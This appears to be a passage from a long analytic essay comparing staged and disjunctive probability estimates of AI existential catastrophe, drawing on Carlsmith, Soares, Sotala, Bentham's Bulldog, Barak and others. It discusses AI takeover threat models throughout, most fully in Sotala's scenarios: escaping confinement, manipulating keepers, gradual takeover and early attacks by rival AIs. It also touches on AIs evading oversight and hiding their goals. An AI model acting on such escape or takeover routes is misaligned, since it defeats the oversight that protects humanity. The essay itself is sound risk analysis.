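Carlsmith tried to check this himself in an appendix by cutting the argument to three premises: that APS systems become possible (65%), that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (35%), and that the dangerous ones then disempower humans catastrophically (20%). The product is 4.6%, half a percentage point below the six-premise answer. Strictly, it should be no lower, because any future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies these three, but Carlsmith regarded differences of that size as noise. The close match is only weak evidence that the number of stages did not matter, because he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his figures consistent.

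In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares feared that the report's probabilities were "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy". He argued that people who want to look reasonably uncertain give each stage a probability near 50%, so an argument with *n* stages tends towards an answer of 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 12.5% for three stages and 1.6% for six, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between them.

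Soares then made his own estimates using both versions. With three premises he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. With six he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, for a total of 69%. He took the drop as a sign that he too had failed to condition properly, and said his actual estimate was higher than either total. But doubling the number of stages lowered his total by only about a tenth, and his six-stage total is still more than 13 times Carlsmith's.

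Much of that difference comes from premises 3 and 5. Substituting Soares's figures for these two premises alone raises Carlsmith's estimate from 5% to 27%. On premise 3, Soares expected that once the first sufficiently capable AI existed, someone would recklessly deploy one before there was enough time to solve alignment. Carlsmith expected researchers to have years to work with such systems and learn from real examples.

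On premise 5, Soares thought that few AIs would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. He also expected governments to waste any warning, as he thought they had wasted the warning of the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith pointed to the strong reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He thought that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, countries might ban research and even threaten to bomb each other's computing centres. The two disagree about how people would behave, and they would still disagree if the argument were divided up differently.

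Conditioning also played some part. Carlsmith told Soares that he had been thinking of raising his probability for premise 5, because AI is more likely to be able to go further in a world where it has already done a trillion dollars of damage. To bring the total to 10% with that change alone, he would have had to raise it from 40% to about 78%.

Soares also wanted the model to give more weight to alternative routes. Carlsmith agreed that his figure was a lower bound, but he did not think that catastrophes in which one of his premises was false made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%, so the omitted routes cannot explain most of the gap between his estimate and Soares's.

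### Carlsmith's case for using stages

Carlsmith replied that avoiding stages is also risky, because someone who compresses an argument into very few premises, or forecasts the conclusion directly, may not notice how many things have to be true. His example was a prediction that you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Treating this as a single event would discard the best reason to doubt it. Carlsmith thought that arguments really differ in how many conditions they depend on, and that a good list of premises should reflect this.

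He also suggested making any common cause a premise of its own. If Trump's chances at every stage depended on whether he was a good campaigner, a forecaster should estimate that first. For AI, Carlsmith listed as possible common causes a sudden jump in capabilities, general incompetence in the world's response, or Yudkowsky being right about the subject. But he doubted that everything was connected. The difficulty of alignment, for example, seems to have little to do with how soon powerful AI arrives.

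The appendix to Carlsmith's report also restated the argument in terms of survival, to counter the feeling that a low number is always the more sceptical one. Soares objected that this was the same argument turned around, in which humanity survives if any one of the premises fails. He wanted Carlsmith to consider an argument in which survival has several requirements, and gave an example with invented numbers. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). The chance of all three is 22.5%.

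Carlsmith found this helpful but asked whether survival needs all three. A mediocre research community might solve an easy problem, or a good one might succeed in less than 20 years. If humanity is certain to survive when all three conditions hold and has a 50% chance otherwise, its overall chance of survival is 61%, not 22.5%. So Soares's example may leave out routes to survival, just as he complained that Carlsmith's report may leave out routes to catastrophe.

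### Asking how humanity reaches safety

Another reviewer of the report objected that its premises focus on how a catastrophe would happen, and preferred to ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe was very unlikely, as board-game players aim for a winning position. In principle the choice should make no difference, because the chance of a catastrophe and the chance of avoiding it add up to 100%. The reviewer thought it mattered in practice because readers of the premises tend to picture one AI, or a few, going wrong. Lasting safety requires every developer to avoid deploying such an AI. If ten developers each had an independent 95% chance of avoiding it, the chance that all ten would do so is only about 60%.

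Carlsmith agreed it was important to reach a state in which nobody deploys an AI that disempowers humanity. But he thought that asking about a good future in general would bring in too many other issues, including deliberate misuse of AI and disasters unrelated to AI.

This complaint is mainly about how to estimate the premises. A careful reader of premises 3 to 5 would already account for the number of developers, but the reviewer worried that people forget to. The reviewer's own figures for the six premises were 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. The reviewer put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by any route at 35–40%. Carlsmith's stages can therefore produce a high estimate, and in this case the routes outside the premises added only five to ten percentage points.

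### Would misaligned AI seek that much power?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, attacks premises 3 and 4 from the opposite side. Both assume that power is useful for almost any goal, so AIs with many different goals would try to get it. Thorstad answers that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. To support premise 5, the argument must show that AIs would want power so much, or care about people so little, that they would accept disempowering all of humanity to get it.

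Thorstad accepts that training can produce faulty goals. In one experiment, an AI trained to open chests with keys also learned to pursue the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. But Thorstad argues that such examples come from very simple systems and fall far short of the misalignment that catastrophe requires, whereas language models understand what people mean. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up its research, GPT-4o refused.

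The general argument is stronger than the test, because a chatbot's answers about an imaginary case are poor evidence of what a more capable AI would do with real power. The security tests in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems also show that an AI can do harm just by carrying out its assigned task. But Thorstad is right that a useful goal is not always worth pursuing whatever the consequences, and a reader who finds this persuasive should lower the probability of premise 3 or 4. Lowering premise 3 from 40% to 10% would reduce Carlsmith's total to 1.3%. This objection is separate from those about multiplication and missing routes.

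### When most possible worlds are safe

In 2022 a health economist used Carlsmith's model to make an unusual argument for optimism in an essay contest on AI risk. The essay included a survey of 42 people from the AI-risk community, 14 of whom described themselves as experts. They estimated the probability of each step in the model, without the 2070 deadline. On average, their direct estimates of the overall risk roughly matched the product of their estimates for the steps. This is some evidence that splitting the risk into stages does not always lower the estimate, although people who answer both kinds of question in one survey may adjust their answers to agree.

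The economist then used the spread of answers to represent uncertainty about the true probability of each step. This gave a best estimate of about 1.6% and a better than even chance that the true risk was below 3%. Simple averages of the survey answers were much higher. The estimates differ because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together, so one very low probability is enough to make the overall risk low.

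Suppose catastrophe needs three steps, and each step has either a 90% or a 10% chance of happening. We consider the two values equally likely for every step.

| Steps with a 90% chance | Share of possible worlds | Risk of catastrophe in such a world |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

The risk is below 10% in seven of every eight possible worlds, but the average across all of them is 12.5%, and someone who does not know which world this is should give that average as their estimate. The fact that most possible worlds are relatively safe is not a reason to lower the estimate, but it may be a reason to spend more effort on finding out which kind of world we live in, which was one of the economist's main recommendations.

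The example also assumes that the three steps are independent. If a single unknown fact makes all three steps likely or all three unlikely, half the worlds have a risk of 72.9% and half have a risk of 0.1%. The average risk rises to 36.5%, and safe worlds are no longer the majority. Carlsmith had tried drawing random values for his own premises and warned that this fails to capture some correlations. The economist acknowledged that the result depended on the structure of the model.

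Experts in the survey thought there was about a three in four chance that people would be unable to stop a misbehaving AI, while the other respondents thought the odds were roughly even. Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about a similar question in premise 5.

### Bentham's Bulldog and the 2.6% estimate

A blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog made a newer staged estimate in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. His stages are five things that might prevent catastrophe, and he gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed.

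| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes AI safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 8.1% |
| After a near miss, people shut the dangerous AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

In January 2026 he lowered the last probability from 30% to 20%, after learning that an AI's weights could probably run on an ordinary PC. This raised the final risk from 2.3% to 2.6%. He thought even a risk this low was insane, and higher than a person's risk of dying in a car accident.

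Bentham's Bulldog had expected the fallacy charge. He replied that people can err in both directions, and that he had explicitly assumed at each stage that the other safeguards had failed. He also thought his case differed from Silver's, because Trump would very likely get through the remaining stages if he got through the first few, while a misaligned AI that gave no warning might still not kill everyone.

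Harms, in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, argued that calling the estimates conditional does not make them so, and found all three of the faults that Yudkowsky had described. The clearest example is at the third stage, where Bentham's Bulldog expected better methods to work partly because developers could steer the AI's drives with reinforcement learning and train it in many environments. But the estimate at that stage is supposed to assume that this kind of training has already failed. Harms called this double counting. If removing it lowered the chance that better methods work from 70% to 30%, the final risk would rise from 2.6% to 6%.

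Harms also objected that the blogger took an "outside view" of each step, relying on a general sense of uncertainty instead of the details. The same habit could make disaster look likely. If someone said that humanity must survive superintelligence in each of the next 100 years, and modestly put the chance of surviving each year at 99%, the chance of dying at some point would be 63%.

According to Harms, the 60% at the fourth stage covers five separate requirements: the AI has to be frightening, people have to notice, they have to join together, they have to win, and they have to keep an existing technology banned. If each had an 80% chance, the chance of all five would be 33%. A commenter replied that survival requires only one safeguard to work if catastrophe requires all of them to fail. Both points are correct, since that one safeguard may itself need several things to go right. Using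 33% at this stage and 30% at the third would bring the risk to about 10%, still far below the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares.

The list also leaves out some routes. Harms mentioned people using an obedient AI to commit an atrocity, a single hostile AI among many friendly ones, and humans gradually losing influence as AIs outcompete them. Bentham's Bulldog had already given a separate 8% to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, so his view of the total danger includes the first of these routes, though his 2.6% does not.

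The other large disagreement is about the second stage. Bentham's Bulldog thought that current models were friendly and that more of the same training would probably keep them so. Harms thought that no existing AI is aligned, and that current models look friendly mainly because they are too weak to do much harm. Much of Harms's criticism concerned reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers reward an AI for responses that people like. A commenter pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog had used the term loosely for all current alignment methods, and Harms conceded that this might undercut much of that criticism. But the looser usage makes the double counting worse, because if the second stage already includes every current method, the third can rely only on methods that nobody has developed yet.

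A low staged estimate can also change quickly. In June 2025, *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025) gave a figure close to the blogger's. About a year later, a follow-up, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, gave one about six times as high. Modest revisions can produce a change that large, because raising each of eleven stages by 18% of its value makes their product about six times as high.

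### Transformative AI by 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders made an even lower estimate in 2023, but of a different outcome. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* estimates a 0.4% chance that, by 2043, AI will be able to do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less. They wrote it for an essay contest whose judges put that chance at roughly 10% to 45%.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
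|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for each human it replaces | 16% |
| Companies build good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
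| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, but believed they had avoided the usual errors. They had made the steps general enough to cover different kinds of AI, and had adjusted their estimates to assume that earlier steps had succeeded, raising some and lowering others. For instance, they expected companies to build chip factories much faster in a world close to transformative AI, but also thought such a world would be more likely to go to war.

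As of late 2026, the first two figures look too low, because AI is far better at programming, mathematics and other intellectual work than it was in 2023. But treating both steps as certain, while leaving the other figures unchanged, only raises the overall estimate from 0.4% to 1.7%.

The third step matters much more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their estimate for it on the computing power of the human brain, and estimated that computers were then about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They expected hardware to improve at most about 100-fold within 15 years. But AI already does some skilled work for much less than $25 an hour, which suggests that many jobs need far less computing than a comparison with the brain implies. The step is not complete, since it covers nearly all human work. If each of the first three steps is now assigned a 90% probability, the product is 7.6%,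 or 19 times the original estimate.

The remaining steps are harder to judge. Robots still do only a small part of the physical work that people do. Companies are building data centres and power supplies on an enormous scale, but whether they are building enough depends on how much computing AI will need. Wars, pandemics, depressions and new laws could interrupt progress at any time before 2043. On the original figures, the chance of avoiding all five kinds of derailment is 38%, so the overall estimate would be 38% even if all the technical steps were certain.

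The argument over the 0.4% is therefore mostly about premises, above all cost. But as an estimate of catastrophe, the figure would leave out important routes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted that an AI could threaten humanity by doing one exceptional thing, such as designing a deadly virus. It would have to do this only once, so the cost would hardly matter, and it would not need to be able to do anyone's job. They set such cases aside because the contest had asked about AI that does nearly all human work. Someone could accept all their figures and still think an AI catastrophe before 2043 was much more likely than 0.4%.

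## Arguments that catastrophe can come about in many ways

Carlsmith assumes in his estimate that AI catastrophe happens only if several conditions all hold. Many of the people most worried about AI think this is backwards, because so many things could go wrong that a critic who rules out one of them has done little to show that catastrophe is unlikely.

Some people defend this belief by listing separate routes to catastrophe. Others take a single doubtful step and find several ways it could happen. Still others list everything survival requires and point out that failing to meet any one requirement would be enough for catastrophe. These arguments differ a good deal in how much they prove.

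### Sotala's table of alternatives

Critics complained that the case for AI risk depends on a long series of events happening in order. Kaj Sotala replied in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that an AI could become dangerously powerful in several ways, and that people would have to block all of them to be safe. The fullest version of this reply is his book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019).

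According to Sotala's summary of the chapter, most discussion of the subject had followed one story, in which researchers build an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Sotala thought this focus hid other dangers and invited the fair criticism that the story has too many specific details. The chapter therefore divides the story into parts and gives alternatives for each.

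An AI might become powerful through a sudden leap in ability. This could happen if someone found a better algorithm when computing power was already cheap, or if AIs designed ever faster or smarter successors. Or people might gradually give machines control of more of society. An AI might also need only a few crucial capabilities to cause a catastrophe, such as hacking, making biological weapons or manipulating people. Sotala pointed out that someone with ordinary human intelligence could start a world war if they controlled a nuclear arsenal.

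The AI must also be able to act freely. It might escape by exploiting a technical flaw or manipulating its keepers. Its owners might release it to make money or commit a crime, or because they trust it, think it deserves freedom, or are dying and desperate. Or it might remain officially confined but give a company such good advice that nobody dares to overrule it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a *decisive* strategic advantage, which is enough power to dominate the world completely. Sotala added the concept of a *major* strategic advantage, which is enough to cause a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. An AI might settle for less than world domination if it had rivals. Suppose two AIs could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so either might attack while its chances of success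 are still slim.

Sotala combined these alternatives into four example scenarios.

| Scenario | Advantage | Source of power | How the AI comes to act freely | Number of AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classic takeover | Decisive | It rapidly improves itself | It escapes | One |
| The gradual takeover | Major | People hand over more and more decisions | Its owners release it for profit | Many |
| The wars of the desperate AIs | Major | A few crucial capabilities | They escape and attack early | Many |
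| Is humanity feeling lucky? | Decisive | A few crucial capabilities | It advises Google, which follows its advice | One |

Each scenario needs an entry from every column, but any entry in a column will do. Even if a critic proves that AIs cannot escape, owners could still release them. But if the critic shows that people will keep effective control of AIs however they use them, all four scenarios fail. There are therefore fewer independent chances of disaster than possible combinations of entries.

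The scenarios also end differently. In the "wars of the desperate AIs" scenario, people eventually contain the AIs, but only after catastrophic damage. Millions could die, but this would not by itself cause humans to lose control permanently. Sotala thought it could still lead to that outcome if the turmoil made it harder for countries to cooperate and so contributed to a later AI project failing even more badly.

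### Catastrophe without a takeover

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a route to catastrophe that does not require an AI with goals of its own. Kasirzadeh calls the usual stories *decisive*, because in them an abrupt event destroys humanity or its prospects. In *accumulative* risk, smaller harms build up and make each other worse until a further shock causes a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover. Climate change is similar, since no single emission of greenhouse gas does much harm.

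Kasirzadeh's example takes place in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, people who no longer trust their governments riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

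This route would remain open even if alignment were easy, so it adds more to the case than another way for a misaligned AI to escape would. Its weak point is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is so connected that a crisis in one region can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. That is a good reason to expect a wider collapse, but not a permanent one, since the world recovered from COVID-19.

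*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, makes the same distinction among what it calls systemic risks. The accumulative risks it describes include mass unemployment, the concentration of power and people's growing dependence on machines.

Boaz Barak's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives a still broader list of possible causes. Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, imagines that the arrival of human-level AI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity. People might have used AI for devastating cyberattacks or biological weapons. Misaligned AI might have taken control or done enormous harm. A few people might have used AI to seize power, or authoritarian countries might have come to dominate democracies. The last possibility is a "hot mess", in which many problems combine and nobody can point to a single cause.

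Barak guesses that a bad outcome would most likely be a hot mess. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, which slows the construction of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce and companies save it for their richest customers. After terrorists use AI in an attack, the American government restricts new models to the companies' own research and to national security. China starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a brief lead and is tempted to strike first.

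Despite all these possibilities, Barak thinks things will more likely than not go very well. This is consistent with there being many routes to catastrophe, because their total probability can be low if each one is unlikely.

Barak also warns that blocking one route can open another. Allowing only governments and a few trusted companies to use the best models would make it harder for terrorists to misuse them but easier for a small group to seize power. Suppose such a rule cuts the risk of catastrophic misuse from 5% to 2% and raises the risk of a power grab from 3% to 5%. The rule then reduces the total risk by at most one percentage point, though someone who looked only at misuse would count three.

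Sotala, Kasirzadeh and Barak list routes to different outcomes. Barak would count a world dominated by authoritarian governments as a disaster, even if humans still controlled every AI in it. Only scenarios that end with humans permanently losing control count toward the probability of that outcome. On Barak's list, those are misaligned AI and perhaps some of the hot messes.

### Several ways to take one step

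Many of Sotala's alternatives are different ways of taking the same step. For example, an AI could become free to act by escaping or because people choose to release it. Rob Bensinger used this kind of argument in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can reason about all the hard sciences at least as well as people do, and he expected it to surpass human scientists immediately or very soon.

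The AI might think faster than people, be much better at mathematics, benefit from extra computers, or be good at improving the computers it runs on. Bensinger thought any one of these advantages would be enough for AI to overtake people rapidly. AI would stay near the human level long enough for society to adjust only if all of them fell short. Bensinger therefore called rapid overtaking disjunctive and a long pause at the human level conjunctive. One precedent was the game of Go, in which AI went in about a year from being unable to win a match against even the weakest professionals to being unbeatable by the strongest.

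If each of the four advantages had an independent 50% chance of being sufficient, there would be about a 94% chance that at least one was sufficient. But a single obstacle might limit all four. If medical research has to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover, faster thought, better mathematics and more computers may all help less than expected, and the combined chance could be close to 50%. Go has no such obstacle, and neither does pure mathematics, where an OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old conjecture, as Barak mentions. AI's successes in these two fields support Bensinger's claim about reasoning more strongly than they support the claim about science as a whole.

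Even if Bensinger's argument succeeded completely, it would settle only one step in the case for catastrophe. An AI far better than people at science would still have to be misaligned and avoid correction. If Bensinger persuaded a reader to raise their probability for this step from 65% to 94%, and their other estimates stayed the same, their estimate of the probability of catastrophe would rise by less than half.

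### Everything that survival requires

The most ambitious disjunctive argument starts from safety. If survival requires A, B and C, then catastrophe needs only one of them to fail:

not (A and B and C) = (not A) or (not B) or (not C)

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, used this form of argument to explain why he put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI in our lifetimes above 90%. People had told him he seemed to expect humanity to thread a needle to reach disaster. He replied that humanity would have to thread a needle to survive, and he sorted the requirements for survival into three groups.

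| What has to go right | Some of the requirements |
|---|---|
| The state of the world | Some way of using the first AGIs would prevent the world's destruction. A leading organisation knows of it, accepts it and has time to carry it out. Governments do not get in the way. |
| The technical work | Alignment researchers have a central part in building AGI. They foresee every lethal problem in time to solve it, often without an AGI to study. |
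| The organisation that builds AGI | Its team cares about alignment in the right way. Its managers can tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure. Nobody leaks the technology, and the team does not split up. |

Soares gave no separate probabilities for the groups. If the groups were independent and equally likely to go well, the chance of survival would be below 10% whenever each had less than about a 46% chance of going well. A reader could therefore give every part of the problem nearly even odds and still reach Soares's conclusion.

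He called the model a toy and acknowledged that doing well on some requirements could make up for doing badly on others. A badly run team might still succeed, for example, if it had a very good technical solution. Humanity might also avoid the problem altogether, perhaps by learning to run copies of human brains on computers before anyone builds AGI.

### The multiple-stage fallacy in reverse

An argument of this form can make catastrophe look too likely, just as a long list of required stages can make it look too unlikely. This is the *reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, in which someone lists many routes to an event, here the ways survival could fail, and adds up probability estimates that are too high.

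In one online dialogue, a fictional optimist makes this charge. A pessimist has argued that perhaps two dozen things will change when AIs become too powerful for people to correct, and that developers will not get all of them right on the first try. The optimist asks why this is not the multiple-stage fallacy. If each of 24 solutions has an independent 95% chance of working, there is only a 29% chance that all of them work, and few people would dare to give each solution a much higher chance.

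The optimist compares this with programs that generate pictures. Such a program must learn what hands and birds look like and which colours go together. These problems are not independent, and picture generators exist, although a sceptic could once have argued that they were bound to fail at something. A long list of difficulties therefore need not make success unlikely. The comparison is less reassuring about the first try, because early picture generators often drew bad hands, and their developers could improve them and try again.

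One reader of the dialogue suggested looking at the developers' record. If a team keeps discovering problems only after they occur, each discovery is a reason to expect it to miss the next one. If it has repeatedly prevented problems, there is more reason to hope it can prevent a fatal one.

Soares had anticipated this objection. He agreed that his requirements were correlated, especially through humanity's general competence, which makes survival more likely than the product of their separate probabilities. But he thought humanity had shown little competence so far. As an example, he said the American government responded to COVID-19 by banning private tests and seizing protective equipment that states had bought.

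An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this judgement. Suppose humanity has an 8% chance of handling AI competently. If it does, each of the three groups has a 95% chance of going well. Otherwise, each has a 20% chance. In either case, the groups' outcomes are independent of each other.

| Assumptions | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 8% chance of competence, three groups of requirements | 7.6% |
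| 8% chance of competence, six groups of requirements | 5.9% |
| 40% chance of competence, three groups of requirements | 35% |

Doubling the number of requirements has little effect on the estimated chance of survival, but raising the chance that humanity is competent has a large one. Soares said much the same. However many problems he listed, his estimate of survival could not fall below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence. He said that being wrong about this was the one thing that could undermine his whole argument.

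The evidence on competence is mixed. Barak cites the same pandemic as an example of a quick response and contrasts it with the slow response to climate change. Bensinger notes that NASA's rocket launches have a high success rate even though many things have to go right at once, and concludes that the disjunctive argument is not decisive on its own. But NASA can learn from failed launches. If a misaligned superintelligence would leave nobody able to try again, success with rockets is weak evidence of success with AI.

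### Would a rogue AI win?

In a comment on Soares's post, a user called titotal objected that the model assumed, but did not list as a premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. titotal thought this was quite unlikely, and added that an AI could do things people did not want without causing human extinction, so a failure of alignment was not the same as an existential catastrophe.

Bensinger answered that human intelligence is a low standard to beat. Evolution did not select people for scientific ability, and the average person cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head in under a second. An AI that could work with hundreds of mathematical structures at once might find whole fields of science that people have missed. Bensinger also cited AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed about 2,500 years of human thought about Go after roughly 72 hours of playing against itself.

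This is a reason to expect an AI to outthink people, but winning a conflict requires more. A Go program begins with as many stones as its opponent and knows all the rules, whereas a rogue AI would begin with whatever computers and money it could obtain, and people could switch off some of its machines. The RAND researchers, who were considering extinction, also thought that an AI would need to control key physical systems and keep working without human help. Bensinger may be right that a sufficiently capable AI would find a way around such obstacles, but the model depends on that separate claim.

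Once titotal's premise is on the list, humanity survives if all of Soares's requirements hold, or if some fail but the rogue AI loses. Bentham's Bulldog put the chance that AI would be unable to defeat humanity at 20%. Including that chance in the first row of the table raises the chance of survival from 7.6% to 26%. Catastrophe is still likely on these figures, but less likely than Soares thought.

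### Four ways to survive

One can list routes to survival as easily as routes to catastrophe. Someone in a discussion of *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* suggested that an earlier survey of proposed responses to AGI was already a list of routes to survival, since each response might succeed. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) developed the idea systematically.

Cappelen and colleagues began with an argument that has two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and each could be false in two ways. They therefore described four survival stories and a difficulty with each.

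- In a *technical plateau*, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity. The difficulty is that progress has been rapid, and millions of AIs no cleverer than people might already be dangerous.
- In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. All countries would have to agree, although each would gain by continuing.
- In *alignment*, powerful AIs have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. But resources are scarce and people intend to control AIs, so conflict seems likely.
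- In *oversight*, people reliably detect and disable dangerous AIs. They would have to do this almost perfectly for thousands of years, because small risks add up.

Destruction requires all four stories to fail. Cappelen and colleagues estimated its probability by multiplying the four stories' chances of failure, each assuming that any earlier stories had failed. They showed what estimates different people might reach.

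| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's estimate of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, but their estimates of survival, 34% and 99.99%, differ by a factor of less than three. Small probabilities of catastrophe are therefore very sensitive to how confident people are in each safeguard. Cappelen and colleagues thought the difficulties ruled out the strong optimist's confidence, and that the risk was at least 5%. Even someone who gave the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% would need to be 75% sure that alignment or oversight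 would work in the remaining cases to keep the risk to 5%.

Their definition of destruction covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It does not cover a world where AIs hold political control but leave people much of their personal freedom. The risk of humans permanently losing control could therefore be higher than the figures in the table.

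The four safeguards also depend on one another. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, pointed out that the best way to oversee powerful AIs may be to use other AIs, which works only if those AIs are aligned. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the subject gives each safeguard a 50% chance of working, but half of the ways for oversight to succeed rely on aligned AI. Oversight then has only a 25% chance of working once alignment has failed, which raises the overall probability of destruction from 6.25% to 9.4%. The moderate optimist who wrote 50% in every column may have forgotten to assume that the earlier safeguards had failed, the mistake Yudkowsky found in Silver's forecast.

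Grossi added that trying one safeguard could weaken another. If an attempted ban cuts off research funding and somebody builds a powerful AI anyway, people may have only outdated methods for controlling it.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raised a different problem. Weak AIs spread throughout the economy might make society fragile even if science never produced a powerful one, so Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk could remain after a technical plateau had apparently kept humanity safe. She compared this to the banking system before a financial crisis. Banks gradually reduced the cash they held, but while they could still borrow from one another, there were no failures to prompt stricter rules. Cappelen and colleagues replied that their model already allowed for slow disasters. If relatively weak AIs caused human extinction over hundreds of years, they would have been powerful enough to do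 it, so there would have been no technical plateau. This definition protects the model from the objection, but it also means that a halt in AI progress would not be enough to show that humanity was safe.

### Which outcome is the default?

Soares described survival as needing everything to go right, while Cappelen and colleagues described it as needing only one thing to go right. Both can be accurate, because alignment may be just one of four ways to survive and still require good theory, a careful company and enough time. Which outcome a person describes as a chain of required steps depends largely on what they expect to happen if nobody does anything special.

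People who expect humanity to survive by default think catastrophe requires a series of unusual events that must all happen, while people who expect powerful AI to be fatal by default think the same about survival. Jack Rabuck noticed this difference in Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Yudkowsky, in a comment that Bensinger quotes. Patel kept calling the end of humanity a "wild" conclusion and asked for the steps that led to it. Yudkowsky thought that most paths led there and that survival was what needed explaining.

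The choice of default affects the estimated probability of catastrophe because people cannot list every possible future, and the default determines what they assume about the ones they leave out. In a hypothetical set of 100 equally likely futures, 15 follow a known route to catastrophe, 40 follow a known route to survival, and 45 follow no route that anyone has thought of. Someone who lists the known routes to catastrophe and assumes that every other future is safe will put the risk at 15%, while someone who lists the known routes to survival and assumes that every other future is fatal will put it at 60%.

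The philosopher Leonard Dung therefore argued that neither side should assume its default without giving reasons. A list of catastrophes gives a lower bound on the risk, and a list of ways to survive gives an upper bound, so forecasters should make both. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong.

Dung also found a survival story that did not fit easily among the original four, in which there are many superhuman AIs, some of them misaligned, but none can take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues accepted this as a fifth story and agreed that in principle their method gives only an upper bound on the risk of catastrophe, but they doubted that the bound was far too high. They compared their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness, a better party or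 a cancelled babysitter. If the friend does not come, the reason is probably on the list. A list of survival stories may be less complete, however, because people know a lot about why guests miss parties but have never seen a society live with AIs more powerful than itself.

Yudkowsky has argued that ignorance of this kind should make people more worried. In a conversation that Bensinger reproduces, he asked how likely people who are very unsure how rockets work should think it is that their own rocket will land safely on target. Aryeh Englander replied that people also disagree about whether building AI resembles aiming a rocket, and that anyone unsure about this should lower their estimate of the risk. Yudkowsky answered that a hard problem always attracts optimists who fail to see the difficulty, so their optimism is not evidence that the problem is easy. That may be a good reason not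 to judge the difficulty by the number of optimists, but it does not show that building AI resembles aiming a rocket.

How AIs behave is better evidence. Barak observes that when current models fail, they usually do something related to the task, such as following the letter of an instruction and ignoring its purpose. They generally do not pretend to work on the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If that remains true of much more capable AIs, developers could use some AIs to monitor others, and it would be less reasonable to expect catastrophe by default. Barak believes it can remain true with enough effort, but does not rule out that secret goals will appear as AIs improve.

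## How lists of routes are overcounted and undercounted

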